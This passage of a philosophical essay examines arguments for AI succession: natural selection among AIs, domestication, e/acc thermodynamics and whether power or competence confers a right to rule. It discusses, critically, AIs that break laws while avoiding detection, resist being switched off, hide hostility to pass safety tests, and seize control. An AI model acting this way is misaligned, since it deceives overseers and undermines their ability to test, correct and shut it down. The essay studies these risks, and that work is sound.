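Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, makes a more direct case that winning would be a bad sign. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries will weaken attempts to control it. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

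In an example from Hendrycks, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so it does better whenever a profitable crime would go unnoticed. Its owner gains business and other companies copy the agent, although perhaps none of them wanted a criminal AI. Similarly, an agent that a business relies on every day is hard to switch off, so it will tend to outlast one that is easy to remove.

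Extra options aren't always an advantage. Customers may avoid a supplier they expect to cheat, just as tit-for-tat punishes a defector. Hendrycks considers this reply and accepts that reciprocity might well develop among AIs, but he thinks they would extend it to humans only while we had something to offer in return. He thinks favouritism towards relatives would also work against us, since AIs have far more in common with each other than with us.

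He also considers the hope that more intelligent AIs will be more moral. This would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. He thinks each condition could hold, but that it would be foolish to rely on all three. For instance, an AI that set out to maximise total pleasure might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy.

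Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends to. An AI that takes over a job and leaves somebody unemployed can count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control. Hendrycks also often calls AIs selfish if they are altruistic towards one another but not towards humans.

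If Hendrycks is right, the winners would probably be bad *for us*. They might still treat one another well and lead excellent lives, so an advocate of AI succession who cares mainly about the successors' lives could accept his view of our prospects and be untroubled by it. However, he argues that unrestrained evolution would be bad for AIs too. Animals have evolved claws, shells and toxins in arms races that cause suffering and often leave no species better off. AIs that had to compete without end could be trapped in the same kind of conflict.

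### Wild selection or domestication?

Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, agree with Hendrycks that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. Dogs bred by humans meet them too. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes his premise with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing. When breeders wanted gentle dogs, they killed the aggressive ones or stopped them from mating, so selfishness reduced fitness.

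Animals are usually considered domesticated if people control their reproduction. Cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. AI systems clearly met this standard when Boudry and Friederich were writing, since GPT-4 didn't create GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. The case for calling AI systems domesticated weakens as they take over the work of designing and choosing their successors.

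Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves the breeders little choice. If a careful company selects for unselfish AIs, a careless rival can release a more selfish and more successful one. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards.

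They accept that AI differs from both. A nuclear reactor can fail in a fairly small number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause harm in ways nobody has thought of, and engineers don't fully understand how it works. They respond to the lack of understanding by pointing out that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is only partly reassuring, because they also mention that some of those experiments went wrong and that varieties of potato often turned poisonous. An AI, unlike a potato, might also behave differently while people are testing it.

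An AI might pass safety tests by hiding its hostility. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 900 are harmless, 90 are openly hostile and 10 hide their hostility. Each round of testing removes 80% of the openly hostile systems, 5% of the hidden ones and none of the harmless ones. After two rounds, about 4 openly hostile systems and 9 hidden ones remain. The harmless share has risen from 90% to nearly 99%, so passing the tests is evidence of being harmless. But most of the remaining hostile systems now hide their hostility, and each further round will remove only about 5% of them.

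Boudry and Friederich object that arguments of this sort assume selfish AIs at the start and so don't explain how selection would create them. That is a fair criticism of anyone who says natural selection must produce deceivers. It is less reassuring in practice, because the example needs only a few hidden systems to begin with, and a quirk of training could produce them. Boudry and Friederich accept that such a catastrophe could happen, but they wouldn't call it Darwinian.

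The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AIs to kill, as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree that AIs which "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision, would be a grave danger. But they doubt that a superintelligence would leave its development to blind selection when it could plan it instead.

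Domestication is the more favourable case for the claim that winning is a sign of goodness, but its support is limited. When people choose which AI to copy, an AI's success is evidence that it suits those people, who may want honesty, flattery or accurate missiles. Hendrycks adds that an AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

To succeed humans, AI would have to win against them, and people can't enforce the rules of a contest they are losing. If AI seized control, its earlier popularity with customers would be weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed them. If people freely handed over control after careful study, the AI's success would be better evidence that it was good, but only because of what they had learned about it beforehand.

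### Has intelligence won?

People who treat success as a sign of value often have our species in mind. Humans are the most intelligent animals and dominate the planet, so intelligence appears to be the best trait evolution has produced, and a more intelligent machine the natural next step. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether intelligence has been so successful.

Klotz separates intrinsic value from two other kinds that people tend to confuse with it. General intelligence has *survival value* if it helps a species last, and *instrumental value* if it helps achieve goals. He accepts that its instrumental value is enormous, but he thinks the evidence for its survival value is poor. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion.

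Mass extinctions don't seem to have favoured intelligence either. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out, and the traits that helped the others survive included small bodies, varied diets and burrowing. Mammals evolved larger brains afterwards, as they moved into habitats the dinosaurs had left empty. Klotz also cites research finding that individual birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given period, but that mammal species with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

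Klotz's boldest claim is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that leads a species to endanger itself. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. He fears that an artificial general intelligence could repeat this pattern faster, even if it shared our values.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The figure of 450 million years is the age of horseshoe crabs as a group, not of any single species, so it is fairer to compare it with the age of mammals, which have existed for over 200 million years. Klotz himself points out survivorship bias, since we notice the simple lineages that lasted and forget the many others that died out. Traits other than intelligence may also endanger the organisms that have them. Cyanobacteria released oxygen into the air, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time,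 and some geologists think this set off a global freeze that could have killed the cyanobacteria too.

Klotz thinks the best objection to his argument is that intelligence might prevent extinctions. In 2022, for example, NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. He answers that humans have so far used their intelligence to create dangers faster than they have learned to control them. That may be true, but, as he acknowledges, 300,000 years of human history is too short a record to settle the matter.

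His more modest conclusion, that the survival value of general intelligence is still an open question, seems right, so whether intelligence "wins" depends on when we judge it, just as Harrington's success did. But understanding, art and moral reasoning may be valuable however long they last, as Klotz partly grants, so a short future for intelligent species wouldn't make intelligence worthless. If the horseshoe crab's long history doesn't make it better than us, our dying out early wouldn't either.

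### When ideas win

Ideas compete too, and some people may be impressed that successionism is spreading among those who know most about AI. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on whether the view is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they work to speed it up and want to think of themselves as good. Others feel sad about becoming obsolete, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Believing that AI's triumph is noble and inevitable relieves all of these tensions.

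Such a story can arise without anyone designing it. People combine existing ideas, such as contempt for human cruelty, concern about prejudice against other kinds of mind, and the thought that AIs are our children. Most combinations don't spread, but one that eases the discomfort gets repeated. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people who work closest to advanced AI. The hypothesis is plausible, though he supports it with quotations rather than measurements.

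The same likelihood ratio applies here. If a comforting idea would spread equally well whether it was true or false, its popularity is not evidence for or against it. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he gives separate reasons, including that most people want their children to inherit the future. Explaining why people find a belief attractive can remove one reason for accepting it, namely that so many clever people do, but it doesn't weaken the other arguments for it.

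One reader objected that someone could write a very similar essay about the spread of concern for AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he has partly similar worries about how ideas of AI doom spread. Frightening stories also spread easily, and belonging to a small group that foresees danger can be as flattering as belonging to one that welcomes the future.

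In some fields, ideas tend to win because they are true. Hendrycks describes how chemistry grew out of alchemy as people learned more about materials. A chemist with a false theory of dyes ruins the cloth and tends to lose customers. But Hendrycks also gives Nazism as an example of an idea that spread rapidly and led to the deaths of millions of Germans, the people it claimed to benefit. Claims about the value of a future run by AI are much harder to test than claims about dyes, because nobody has seen such a future.

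AI systems now take part in this competition. According to Kulveit, chatbot personas that claim to be conscious can win protection and attention from users, who then help them spread. Companies have the opposite incentive and often instruct their assistants to deny being conscious. If a million chatbots all claimed to be conscious, or all denied it, that would mostly be evidence of what people had rewarded them for saying.

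## Does evolution have a direction we ought to serve?

The worse side can win any single contest, whether between moths, companies or ideas. Someone who accepts this might still think that evolution as a whole has a direction, and that people ought to help it along. Over about four billion years, the most complex thing on Earth has gone from a microbe to a human brain, and a superintelligent machine looks like the next step, as it does in Richard Sutton's four stages of the universe.

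### Julian Huxley's progress and Broad's reply

The biologist Julian Huxley gave the Romanes Lecture in 1943, fifty years after his grandfather T. H. Huxley gave it. His grandfather had set morality against the course of nature, but Julian thought evolution could guide morality. Philosophy for Life's *Julian Huxley and evolutionary spirituality* describes his "evolutionary humanism", which rejected gods but kept a story about the whole cosmos, in which mind and matter are both forms of a single "world-stuff" that evolution develops towards greater complexity.

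Huxley knew that most lineages specialise, stand still or die out rather than advance, so he defined progress as a rise in the *upper* level that life has reached. He judged that level by how far organisms control their surroundings and how little they depend on particular conditions. A mammal that keeps its own body warm, for example, depends less on the weather than a lizard does. He thought that only human beings could now take progress further, that progress was the most desirable of evolution's many directions, and that our ethical standards should fit it.

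The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad criticised the lecture in the journal *Mind* in 1944. He accepted that knowledge of evolution can help us predict the results of our actions, but denied that we can learn from it which results are good in themselves. If evolution has taken many directions and Huxley picks out one as the most desirable, he must already have a standard of what is desirable. A pessimist who thinks that pain outweighs everything else could agree with Huxley about all the biology and still conclude that life took a turn for the worse when nervous systems appeared.

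### Thermodynamics and the evolution fairy

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, starts from physics instead of biology. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) begins with *dissipative adaptation*, the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter can organise itself when an outside source of energy drives it. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, and bayeslord is also a pseudonym. They take England's theory to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Free energy is energy that can do work, like the energy in petrol, and entropy is roughly a measure of how disordered and spread out things are.

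They treat nearly everything else as a special case of this. In their view, living things replicate because more copies use up free energy faster, and intelligence helps them find more of it. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to wherever civilisation can use them. They want to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the process. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and think that intelligence will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars.

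Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena magazine in March 2026, tells a similar story in which humanity has a purpose. Davis says the finch's curved beak has the purpose of cracking nuts, even though nobody designed it, because that is why such beaks exist and how finches use them. She suggests that humans have a purpose in the same sense: "man evolved to mine the silicon". She imagines an "evolution fairy" who wants to create superintelligence because nothing would be fitter. Computer chips can't assemble themselves in a pond, but carbon compounds can keep recombining until some of them start to replicate. So the fairy starts with carbon and waits for it to produce creatures clever enough to purify silicon.

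The comparison with the beak fails because natural selection, without the fairy's foresight, can't favour a trait for what it will lead to in a hundred thousand years. Curved beaks exist because earlier ones cracked nuts and so helped finches survive. Our ancestors' brains helped them find food and keep allies, but none of those ancestors left more children by building a superintelligence. That leaves a weaker sense of "purpose", in which a thing's purpose is just its largest effect, but then the purpose of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was to make room for large mammals.

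Davis argues that a function gives us a satisfying purpose only if it is also good. She cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which humans discover that aliens bred them as food. We would then know what we were for, but few of us would embrace it as the meaning of life. Her argument therefore requires that the superintelligence be worth creating, and its worth has to come from something other than our having evolved to build it.

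### Is there a trend?

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought people misread the rise from microbes to humans. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, he described the history of life as "not necessarily progressive". His book *Full House* (1996) explains how the most complex organisms could keep getting more complex even if nothing pushed life in that direction. Clean Language's *Has biological progress had too much to drink* summarises the central idea, which is that life began beside a "left wall" of simplicity. An organism can't be much simpler than a bacterium and still be alive, so random changes have room to spread only towards greater complexity.

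A small model shows how this works. Imagine 1,024 lineages that all start at complexity level 0, the lowest possible. In each period, a lineage has an equal chance of going up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 0 can't go lower and stays where it is. After ten periods, we should expect to find:

| Level | Lineages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 252 |
| 1–2 | 420 |
| 3–4 | 240 |
| 5–6 | 90 |
| 7–8 | 20 |
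| 9–10 | 2 |

The highest level reached has risen from 0 to about 9 or 10, and the average from 0 to about 2, yet no lineage was ever more likely to go up than down when both were possible. Level 0 is still the most common level. An observer at level 10 who traced her ancestry would find ten upward steps in a row and might well suspect that the rise was planned.

The record for complexity can rise even if complexity is a handicap. Suppose a lineage has a 40% chance of going up one level of complexity in each period and a 60% chance of going down one, with level 0 as the minimum. In the long run, a third of lineages will be at level 0 and the average level will be only 2. But about one lineage in a million will be at level 34 or higher, so a world with enough lineages will still contain some very complex ones.

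Real life looks broadly like this. A 1996 Science Musings column on Gould's book says the peak of the curve is still where it always was, with bacteria. Gould made a mirror-image argument about baseball. Nobody in the major leagues has hit .400 over a season since 1941. Fans took this as a sign that batting had declined, but Gould argued that batters, pitchers and fielders had all improved, which narrowed the gap between the best players and the rest. In both cases, people drew the wrong conclusion about the whole from its extreme. Huxley's definition of progress invites this mistake because it considers only the upper level.

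Gould sometimes claimed more than this. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, he says that there is "no progress in evolution" and that much of it leads to less complexity. The left-wall argument shows that the record for complexity could have risen without any push, but not that there was no push. To find out, biologists can study lineages well away from the wall, where random change should make descendants simpler about as often as more complex. The palaeontologist Dan McShea did this for the backbones of mammals and found no general tendency towards complexity. This evidence is useful but covers only one part of the body in one group of animals.

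The argument is much weaker against a trend in technology. According to Arena, the first computer to use transistors had 93 of them, whereas the most advanced chips now have over 200 billion. Random drift can't explain that increase. Engineers deliberately made transistors smaller because people wanted faster computers, so the trend is evidence of human preferences and not evidence that the universe has a purpose.

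The philosopher Bertrand Russell raised a different doubt in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*. He argued that the history of life on one planet is a tiny and probably unrepresentative sample of events. He imagined a visitor from another planet who had studied only one human, a boy, from childhood until he came of age. The visitor might conclude that humans keep getting taller and wiser forever.

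### Does physics supply the push?

A defender of e/acc could reply that thermodynamics holds everywhere, so her sample is not one planet. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes the core of the movement as the idea that a "simple and powerful principle" favours ever more complex and intelligent life. The physics does contain an exponential. The physicist Gavin Crooks proved a result that compares the chance of a process with the chance of its exact reversal:

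P(process) / P(reversal) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy the process produces, in suitable units. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. When a library burns down, σ is so large that the ashes never turn back into books.

But the formula doesn't compare a library that burns with one that doesn't, so it gives us no reason to expect a fire, let alone to start one. To know which of two different futures is more likely, we also need to know which changes can get started and how fast they happen. At room temperature and pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, yet diamonds last for billions of years because their atoms have no easy way to rearrange themselves. England's theory is about when driven matter will organise itself, and applying it to markets and superintelligence would take a great deal of further argument.

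Life isn't especially good at producing entropy either. A lifeless planet that absorbs sunlight and radiates it away as heat produces roughly as much entropy as a living planet that absorbs the same amount of sunlight. Most of the entropy in the observable universe is in black holes, so if the universe wanted entropy, we could serve it better by pushing matter into black holes than by growing the economy.

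### Would more of it be better?

Even if life tends towards complexity, somebody has to judge that this is an improvement. Bertrand Russell remarked that people call the development from the protozoon, a single-celled organism, to the philosopher an advance, but "it is the philosopher, not the protozoon, who gives us this assurance". He illustrated this with a story from the ancient Chinese philosopher Chuang Tzu. An official tells some pigs that they can hardly object to dying, since he will fatten them for three months, fast on their behalf and lay them on a carved dish. He admits that, from the pigs' point of view, it might be better to eat bran and live, but then returns to his own, from which an honourable death seems worthwhile.

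Russell's remark exposes a bias, but a biased judge can still be right. A protozoon has no opinion on the matter, and a philosopher may have excellent reasons to be glad not to be one. The charge of self-flattery also doesn't apply to successionists in quite the same way, since they are humans who rank something else above themselves. But they often rank it by qualities they admire in themselves, such as intelligence and technical skill. The pigs in Chuang Tzu's story, at least, correspond to the people in the AI debate who would rather go on living.

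We can test whether we really value a quantity by imagining a world with as much of it as possible and nothing else. Mathematicians measure the *algorithmic complexity* of a string by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of "01" repeated a million times is simple because a very short program can print it. A novel is more complex, but compression software can shrink it to perhaps a third of its size because letters and words follow patterns. A long record of coin tosses has no patterns to exploit, so any program that prints it must be about as long as the record itself. By this measure, the most complex possible library would contain only random noise.

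Entropy does no better. In a closed box, it is highest when the contents have become an evenly dispersed gas. If we value order instead, the maximum is something like a perfect crystal at absolute zero, where nothing happens. Computer scientists have looked for a measure that gives both noise and crystals low scores. Charles Bennett's *logical depth*, for instance, is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest description. This seems closer to what people admire in a brain or a rainforest, but a machine could score highly by recording the results of a very long, pointless calculation.

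"Intelligence" is harder to test because nobody has a formula for it. A system could be enormously intelligent on the goal-based definition that Sutton endorses and use all of that intelligence to make paperclips. The notes on e/acc describe turning free energy into "utility". If "utility" means well-being, it isn't a quantity in thermodynamics, and if it means whatever helps civilisation grow, we still have to ask whether the growth is good. Daniel Faggella's broader term "potentia" doesn't name a single measurable quantity, so the test doesn't apply to it directly.

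Advocates of succession might reasonably object that the test is too harsh, because many good things look bad in isolation and at their maximum. Pleasure is good, yet a universe containing only one pleasant sensation, repeated endlessly, strikes many people as a poor one. Complexity can likewise fail the test and still have some value, though it can't be the only thing that does. But advocates need to show more than that, because they are asking people to give up control of the future, and perhaps their lives, for the sake of complexity. If complexity is one good among several, they have to say how much of the others it is worth.

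### Why help the trend along?

Suppose the trend is real and more complexity would be good. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that when critics accuse e/acc supporters of the naturalistic fallacy, the supporters say that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose, instead of answering the charge. If they are right, helping the universe is pointless too, because the trend will continue without us. If people can slow or redirect the trend, they have a choice, and anyone who tells them to accelerate it needs to give a reason.

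A reader's comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrates how badly "the universe wills it" works as a reason. In the comment, a doctor declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer and explains that the universe wills her body to return its nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus to younger living things. A defender of e/acc would call this a caricature. She might argue that life and intelligence are worth expanding, so we should fight whatever sets them back, including cancer. That is a much better position, but it relies on the value of life and intelligence. She can't use the laws of thermodynamics to decide which processes to help, because tumours obey them just as doctors do.

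The most defensible version of the argument for acceleration is that perhaps the outcome is fixed but its date isn't, and a good outcome is better sooner. Nick Bostrom compared the losses from delay and from catastrophe in 2003, and the arithmetic fairly clearly favours reducing risk over speed. If civilisation could last a billion years, a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of that. If people used the century to lower the risk of losing everything by one percentage point, the expected gain would be ten million years. Delay is worse for people alive today, some of whom would die before better medicine arrived. That is a serious reason to hurry medical research, but those people would gain nothing from a successor that replaced them.

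Jezos and bayeslord also argue that if every species in our ancestry had feared evolutionary forks, we would never have existed. This is true in a sense, but when a lineage forks, both branches can survive, as the human and chimpanzee branches did. Our existence also depended on an asteroid strike and on many wars and famines that brought particular couples together. We can be glad to exist without wanting another asteroid strike, war or famine.

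Their case for variety may even count against succession. They cite the statistician R. A. Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, and they infer that a society should protect variety. But selection uses variety up. If two variants have fitnesses of 1.2 and 1.0, the variance is 0.01 when each makes up half the population, but only about 0.0004 when the fitter one makes up 99%. An AI that outcompeted everybody else would leave very little variety, so a consistent accelerationist has some reason to oppose a single winner.

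Davis offers a different reason to build minds far greater than ours, a kind of wager. If life has some ultimate meaning, such minds will be better at finding it. If it has none, nothing ever mattered, and we lose nothing by building them. She admits that digital minds might lack some moral sense that humans have, but sees no reason to assume so.

The wager leaves out at least two possibilities. On a constructivist view like Sharon Street's, things matter because creatures value them. The universe would then have no ultimate point for a superintelligence to discover, but people would still lose a great deal if it killed them. Or there may be a moral truth that a superintelligence could discover and then ignore, as intelligent people sometimes do. Davis is surely right that humans are not the kindest or happiest creatures possible, but it doesn't follow that the ones we build next will be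 kinder or happier.

### Complexity as a condition of rich minds

The best defence of complexity is that rich minds need it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a human has about 86 billion. Friendship, mathematics and grief for a dead parent probably require a number much closer to the human one. If so, the growth of complexity on Earth made possible most of what we care about, and more complex minds might enjoy goods that we can't imagine, just as a roundworm can't imagine music. Julian Huxley may have had something similar in mind, since he valued higher organisation partly for the new kinds of experience it allowed.

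I find this reply convincing, but it makes complexity valuable only as a means, in the way a violin's intricate construction is valuable because people can play music on it. On this view, the value comes from minds and what their lives are like. Complexity that supports no mind, such as the random library's, has no value of its own, and a highly complex mind in constant agony would make the world worse. An advocate of succession who takes this line has to show that AI successors would be conscious and that their lives would go well, and neither follows from how complex they are or how much energy they use.

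The founders of e/acc seem to agree that consciousness matters. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* tells readers not to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, which feel nothing, because they would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. Someone who cared only about energy and growth would not need this reassurance. The notes support it only with the suggestion that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. In Bostrom's scenario, by contrast, competition gradually replaces people with unconscious modules. If zombies did compete better, the founders would have to choose between consciousness and what they call the will of the universe.

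## Does superior power or competence give a right to rule?

An advocate of AI succession could argue from politics instead of evolution that whoever is strongest or wisest has a right to rule, and that AI will soon be both. If so, people ought to obey an AI government even if it makes the future no happier than they would have made it. Hardly anyone now defends the claim about strength, though some great philosophers came close to it. The claim about wisdom has able defenders, and people who build AI argued about it in public in the autumn of 2026.

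### Thrasymachus and Callicles

In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, says that justice is nothing but the advantage of the stronger. He means that every government makes laws to suit itself and calls its subjects just when they obey. Socrates answers that a ruler, like a doctor, properly works for the good of those in his care. Thrasymachus replies that shepherds also take good care of their sheep, even though the sheep will be eaten.

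Thrasymachus may be largely right about why governments make laws, but he gives nobody a reason to obey them. If "just" only means "suits the powerful", calling our submission to a powerful AI "just" means only that it would suit the AI.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles argues that the stronger have a natural right to rule the weaker and to have more than they do. He thinks this right can be seen among animals and among states, and that the weak majority invented rules about equality to hold back their betters. One of his examples is Xerxes's invasion of Greece, which is weak support for his view because the Greeks won.

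Socrates points out that the many, acting together, are stronger than any one man, so by Callicles's own standard their laws about equality are naturally just. Callicles then says that by "stronger" he meant wiser and braver in public affairs, not physically stronger. This changes his claim from one about power to one about competence, a shift people also easily make when they call AI "superior". Socrates's argument about the many would also protect humans only while they could jointly overpower the machines.

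### Spinoza's fish and Hobbes's God

In *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), Baruch Spinoza equates natural right with power. He writes that big fish eat little ones "by sovereign natural right". He argues that nature as a whole has a right to do anything it can, and that each creature, as part of nature, therefore has a right to do whatever is in its power. Grey, in *The Metaphysics of Natural Right in Spinoza*, expects many readers to find this "beyond the pale", even if a "right" here means only something like a permission.

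If right is equated with power, as in Spinoza, a right can hardly be more than a permission. The pike may eat the minnow, but the minnow has no duty to stay and be eaten. On this view, a superintelligent AI would have a right to take over the world if it could, and people would have the same right to switch it off if they could. Legitimate authority includes a claim to obedience, which Spinoza's equation doesn't provide. Spinoza didn't favor tyranny either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Political Philosophy* credits him with forceful arguments for democratic government and freedom of thought.

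Thomas Hobbes came closer to describing a superintelligence. In *Leviathan* (1651), he derives God's right to rule from "irresistible power", not from the gratitude people might owe their creator. Hobbes thinks that everyone naturally has a right to everything, including ruling everyone else. People give up this right by agreement, because nobody is strong enough to enforce it and trying would mean endless war. A being whom nobody could resist would have no reason to give it up. In a passage of his earlier book *De Cive* that Grey quotes, Hobbes finds the same lesson in the Book of Job. When Job protests that he has done nothing to deserve his suffering, God answers with arguments "drawn not from Job's sin but from his own power".

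Hobbes's argument counts against the view that AI owes us obedience because we made it. If creating people doesn't give God a right to rule them, building an AI presumably doesn't give a company a right to rule the AI. But Hobbes also struggles to explain why the weaker party should have a *duty* to obey. In *De Cive* he says that someone who despairs of resisting cannot help yielding. That would explain why people submitted to an invincible AI, but it wouldn't show that they would be wrong to escape if they found a way.

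### Rousseau's brigand

In *The Social Contract*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1762) gave the classic argument that force creates no right to rule. Yielding to force, he writes, is "an act of necessity, not of will", or at most a prudent act, and he cannot see how it could be a duty. If force did create right, anyone who overcame the strongest would acquire his right, and anyone who could disobey safely would be entitled to do so. Since such a right "perishes when force fails", it adds nothing to force.

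If force gave a right to rule, that right would belong to whoever was winning at the time. Suppose one AI seizes power on Monday, engineers disable it on Tuesday, and a rival AI takes over on Wednesday. The engineers would have been in the wrong until they succeeded, and they would have lost their own right to rule on Wednesday.

Rousseau imagines a brigand with a pistol surprising him at the edge of a wood. He would have to hand over his purse, but conscience wouldn't oblige him to if he could safely keep it. He gives a similar answer to people who say that all power comes from God, replying that all sickness does too and we still call the doctor.

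Hobbes could object that a right based on irresistible power never lapses, because such power never fails. But a robber whose pistol never jams has no better claim to a purse than one whose pistol sometimes does, because his victim has less hope of keeping the money but no less right to it.

### Gentleness without justice

Even if Rousseau is right, a much stronger AI might owe us nothing beyond kindness. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that rules of justice, especially those about property, exist because they are useful and stop applying when they are not. Nobody owns the air, since there is plenty for everyone. In a starving city under siege, nobody would blame people for taking food wherever they found it.

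Hume then imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own nothing that we wanted.

Humans could be the weak creatures in relation to a superintelligent AI. Suppose the AI wants to cover a valley, including a village, with solar panels. Justice would require it to get the villagers' agreement, or at least to follow compensation rules that bound both sides, while gentleness would require only that it move them kindly, as a considerate builder moves hedgehogs.

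Hume thinks that animals are plainly in this position. He adds that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" toward them as toward animals, and that Europeans threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. His word "imagine" suggests that the Europeans had overestimated the gap. The example is also a reason not to rely on the gentleness of the strong, because the Europeans did not treat the Indians gently.

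In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier holds that moral rules are constraints that self-interested people would rationally accept because each does better if everyone accepts them. Beings from whom we have nothing to gain fall outside such an agreement. Gauthier recognises that this excludes animals and some people born with severe disabilities.

Humans could also be left out of agreements that depend on mutual benefit. Suppose people run power stations that an AI needs, and the work is worthwhile to them only if they receive at least 2 units of resources. If robots that could do the same work would cost the AI 6 units, any payment between 2 and 6 would benefit both sides, so both would have a reason to make an agreement and keep it. If the cost of the robots fell to 1 unit, no payment would benefit both sides.

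Trade can benefit even someone who is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she can't copy herself and her time is worth more in the operating theatre. An AI that could run another copy of itself for less than it costs to feed a person would not need the person.

Gauthier also has a rule against improving one's own position by making others worse off than they would have been in one's absence. This rule would protect the villagers, but he thinks it is rational to accept it only when there is a prospect of cooperation. People would therefore lose its protection once the AI had nothing left to gain from them, which is when they would need it most.

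The British philosopher Brian Barry replied in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that rules of this kind don't amount to justice, because people normally think justice matters most where power is most unequal. The conquest of the Americas was a grave injustice, and the victims' inability to defend themselves makes it worse, if anything. Barry also thought an agreement based on relative strength is a truce, which either side has reason to reopen as soon as it grows stronger. He preferred rules that nobody seeking fair terms could reasonably reject. The villagers, however weak, could reasonably reject a rule that let the AI move them whenever it liked.

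Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), starts from people with severe disabilities, some of whom threaten nobody and will never produce anything that others can trade for. Yet a state that refused to educate a disabled girl would treat her unjustly, not just ungenerously. Nussbaum concludes that a being's entitlements come from its dignity and from what it needs to flourish, and she extends this to animals.

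Barry and Nussbaum seem right about what justice requires, but Hume and Gauthier still matter because they explain why the strong so often ignore it. The villagers can't restrain an AI that doesn't care about fairness by arguing that it is being unfair, however good their argument. Designers who want an AI to care about fairness should make sure it does while they are still stronger than it is.

The reply also applies to how people treat AI systems. People can now delete or retrain these systems at will, so the systems are in much the same position as Hume's weak creatures. If strength doesn't settle what the strong owe the weak, then what we owe AI systems depends on whether they have moral status, not on our power over them.

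None of this gives the strong a right to rule. Even if Hume were correct and the AI owed humans no justice, humans would still have no duty to obey it.

### Raz on authority as a service

Competence is a better basis for authority than force. Plato compared the state to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although only one man aboard understands navigation. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out the best modern version of the idea, the "service conception", in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

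Raz thinks that authorities exist to serve the people who obey them. Someone normally has authority over a person who would probably act better, by the reasons that already apply to him, if he followed her directives than if he weighed those reasons himself. She should base her directives on those reasons, and he should let a directive replace his own assessment instead of counting it as one more consideration.

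Arithmetic supports that last requirement, even though it sounds servile. Suppose a patient repeatedly has to choose between two doses of a drug. On his own, he would pick the right one 70% of the time. His pharmacist picks it 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 32% of cases, made up of 28.5% in which the pharmacist is right and 3.5% in which the patient is. So if he overrules her whenever they disagree, he will be wrong in about 89% of those disagreements.

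A superintelligent AI might be better than any human at setting interest rates, planning vaccinations and drafting treaties. Raz's account limits how much authority this competence could give it. Authority has to be justified area by area, so being brilliant at scheduling trains would give an AI no authority over religion. People also need good grounds for believing that the authority meets the test, so an AI whose wisdom nobody could recognise would have no right to their obedience.

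In "The Problem of Authority" (2006), Raz also limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker with a perfect record might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but choosing her own husband matters in itself, so she isn't obliged to marry the matchmaker's choice.

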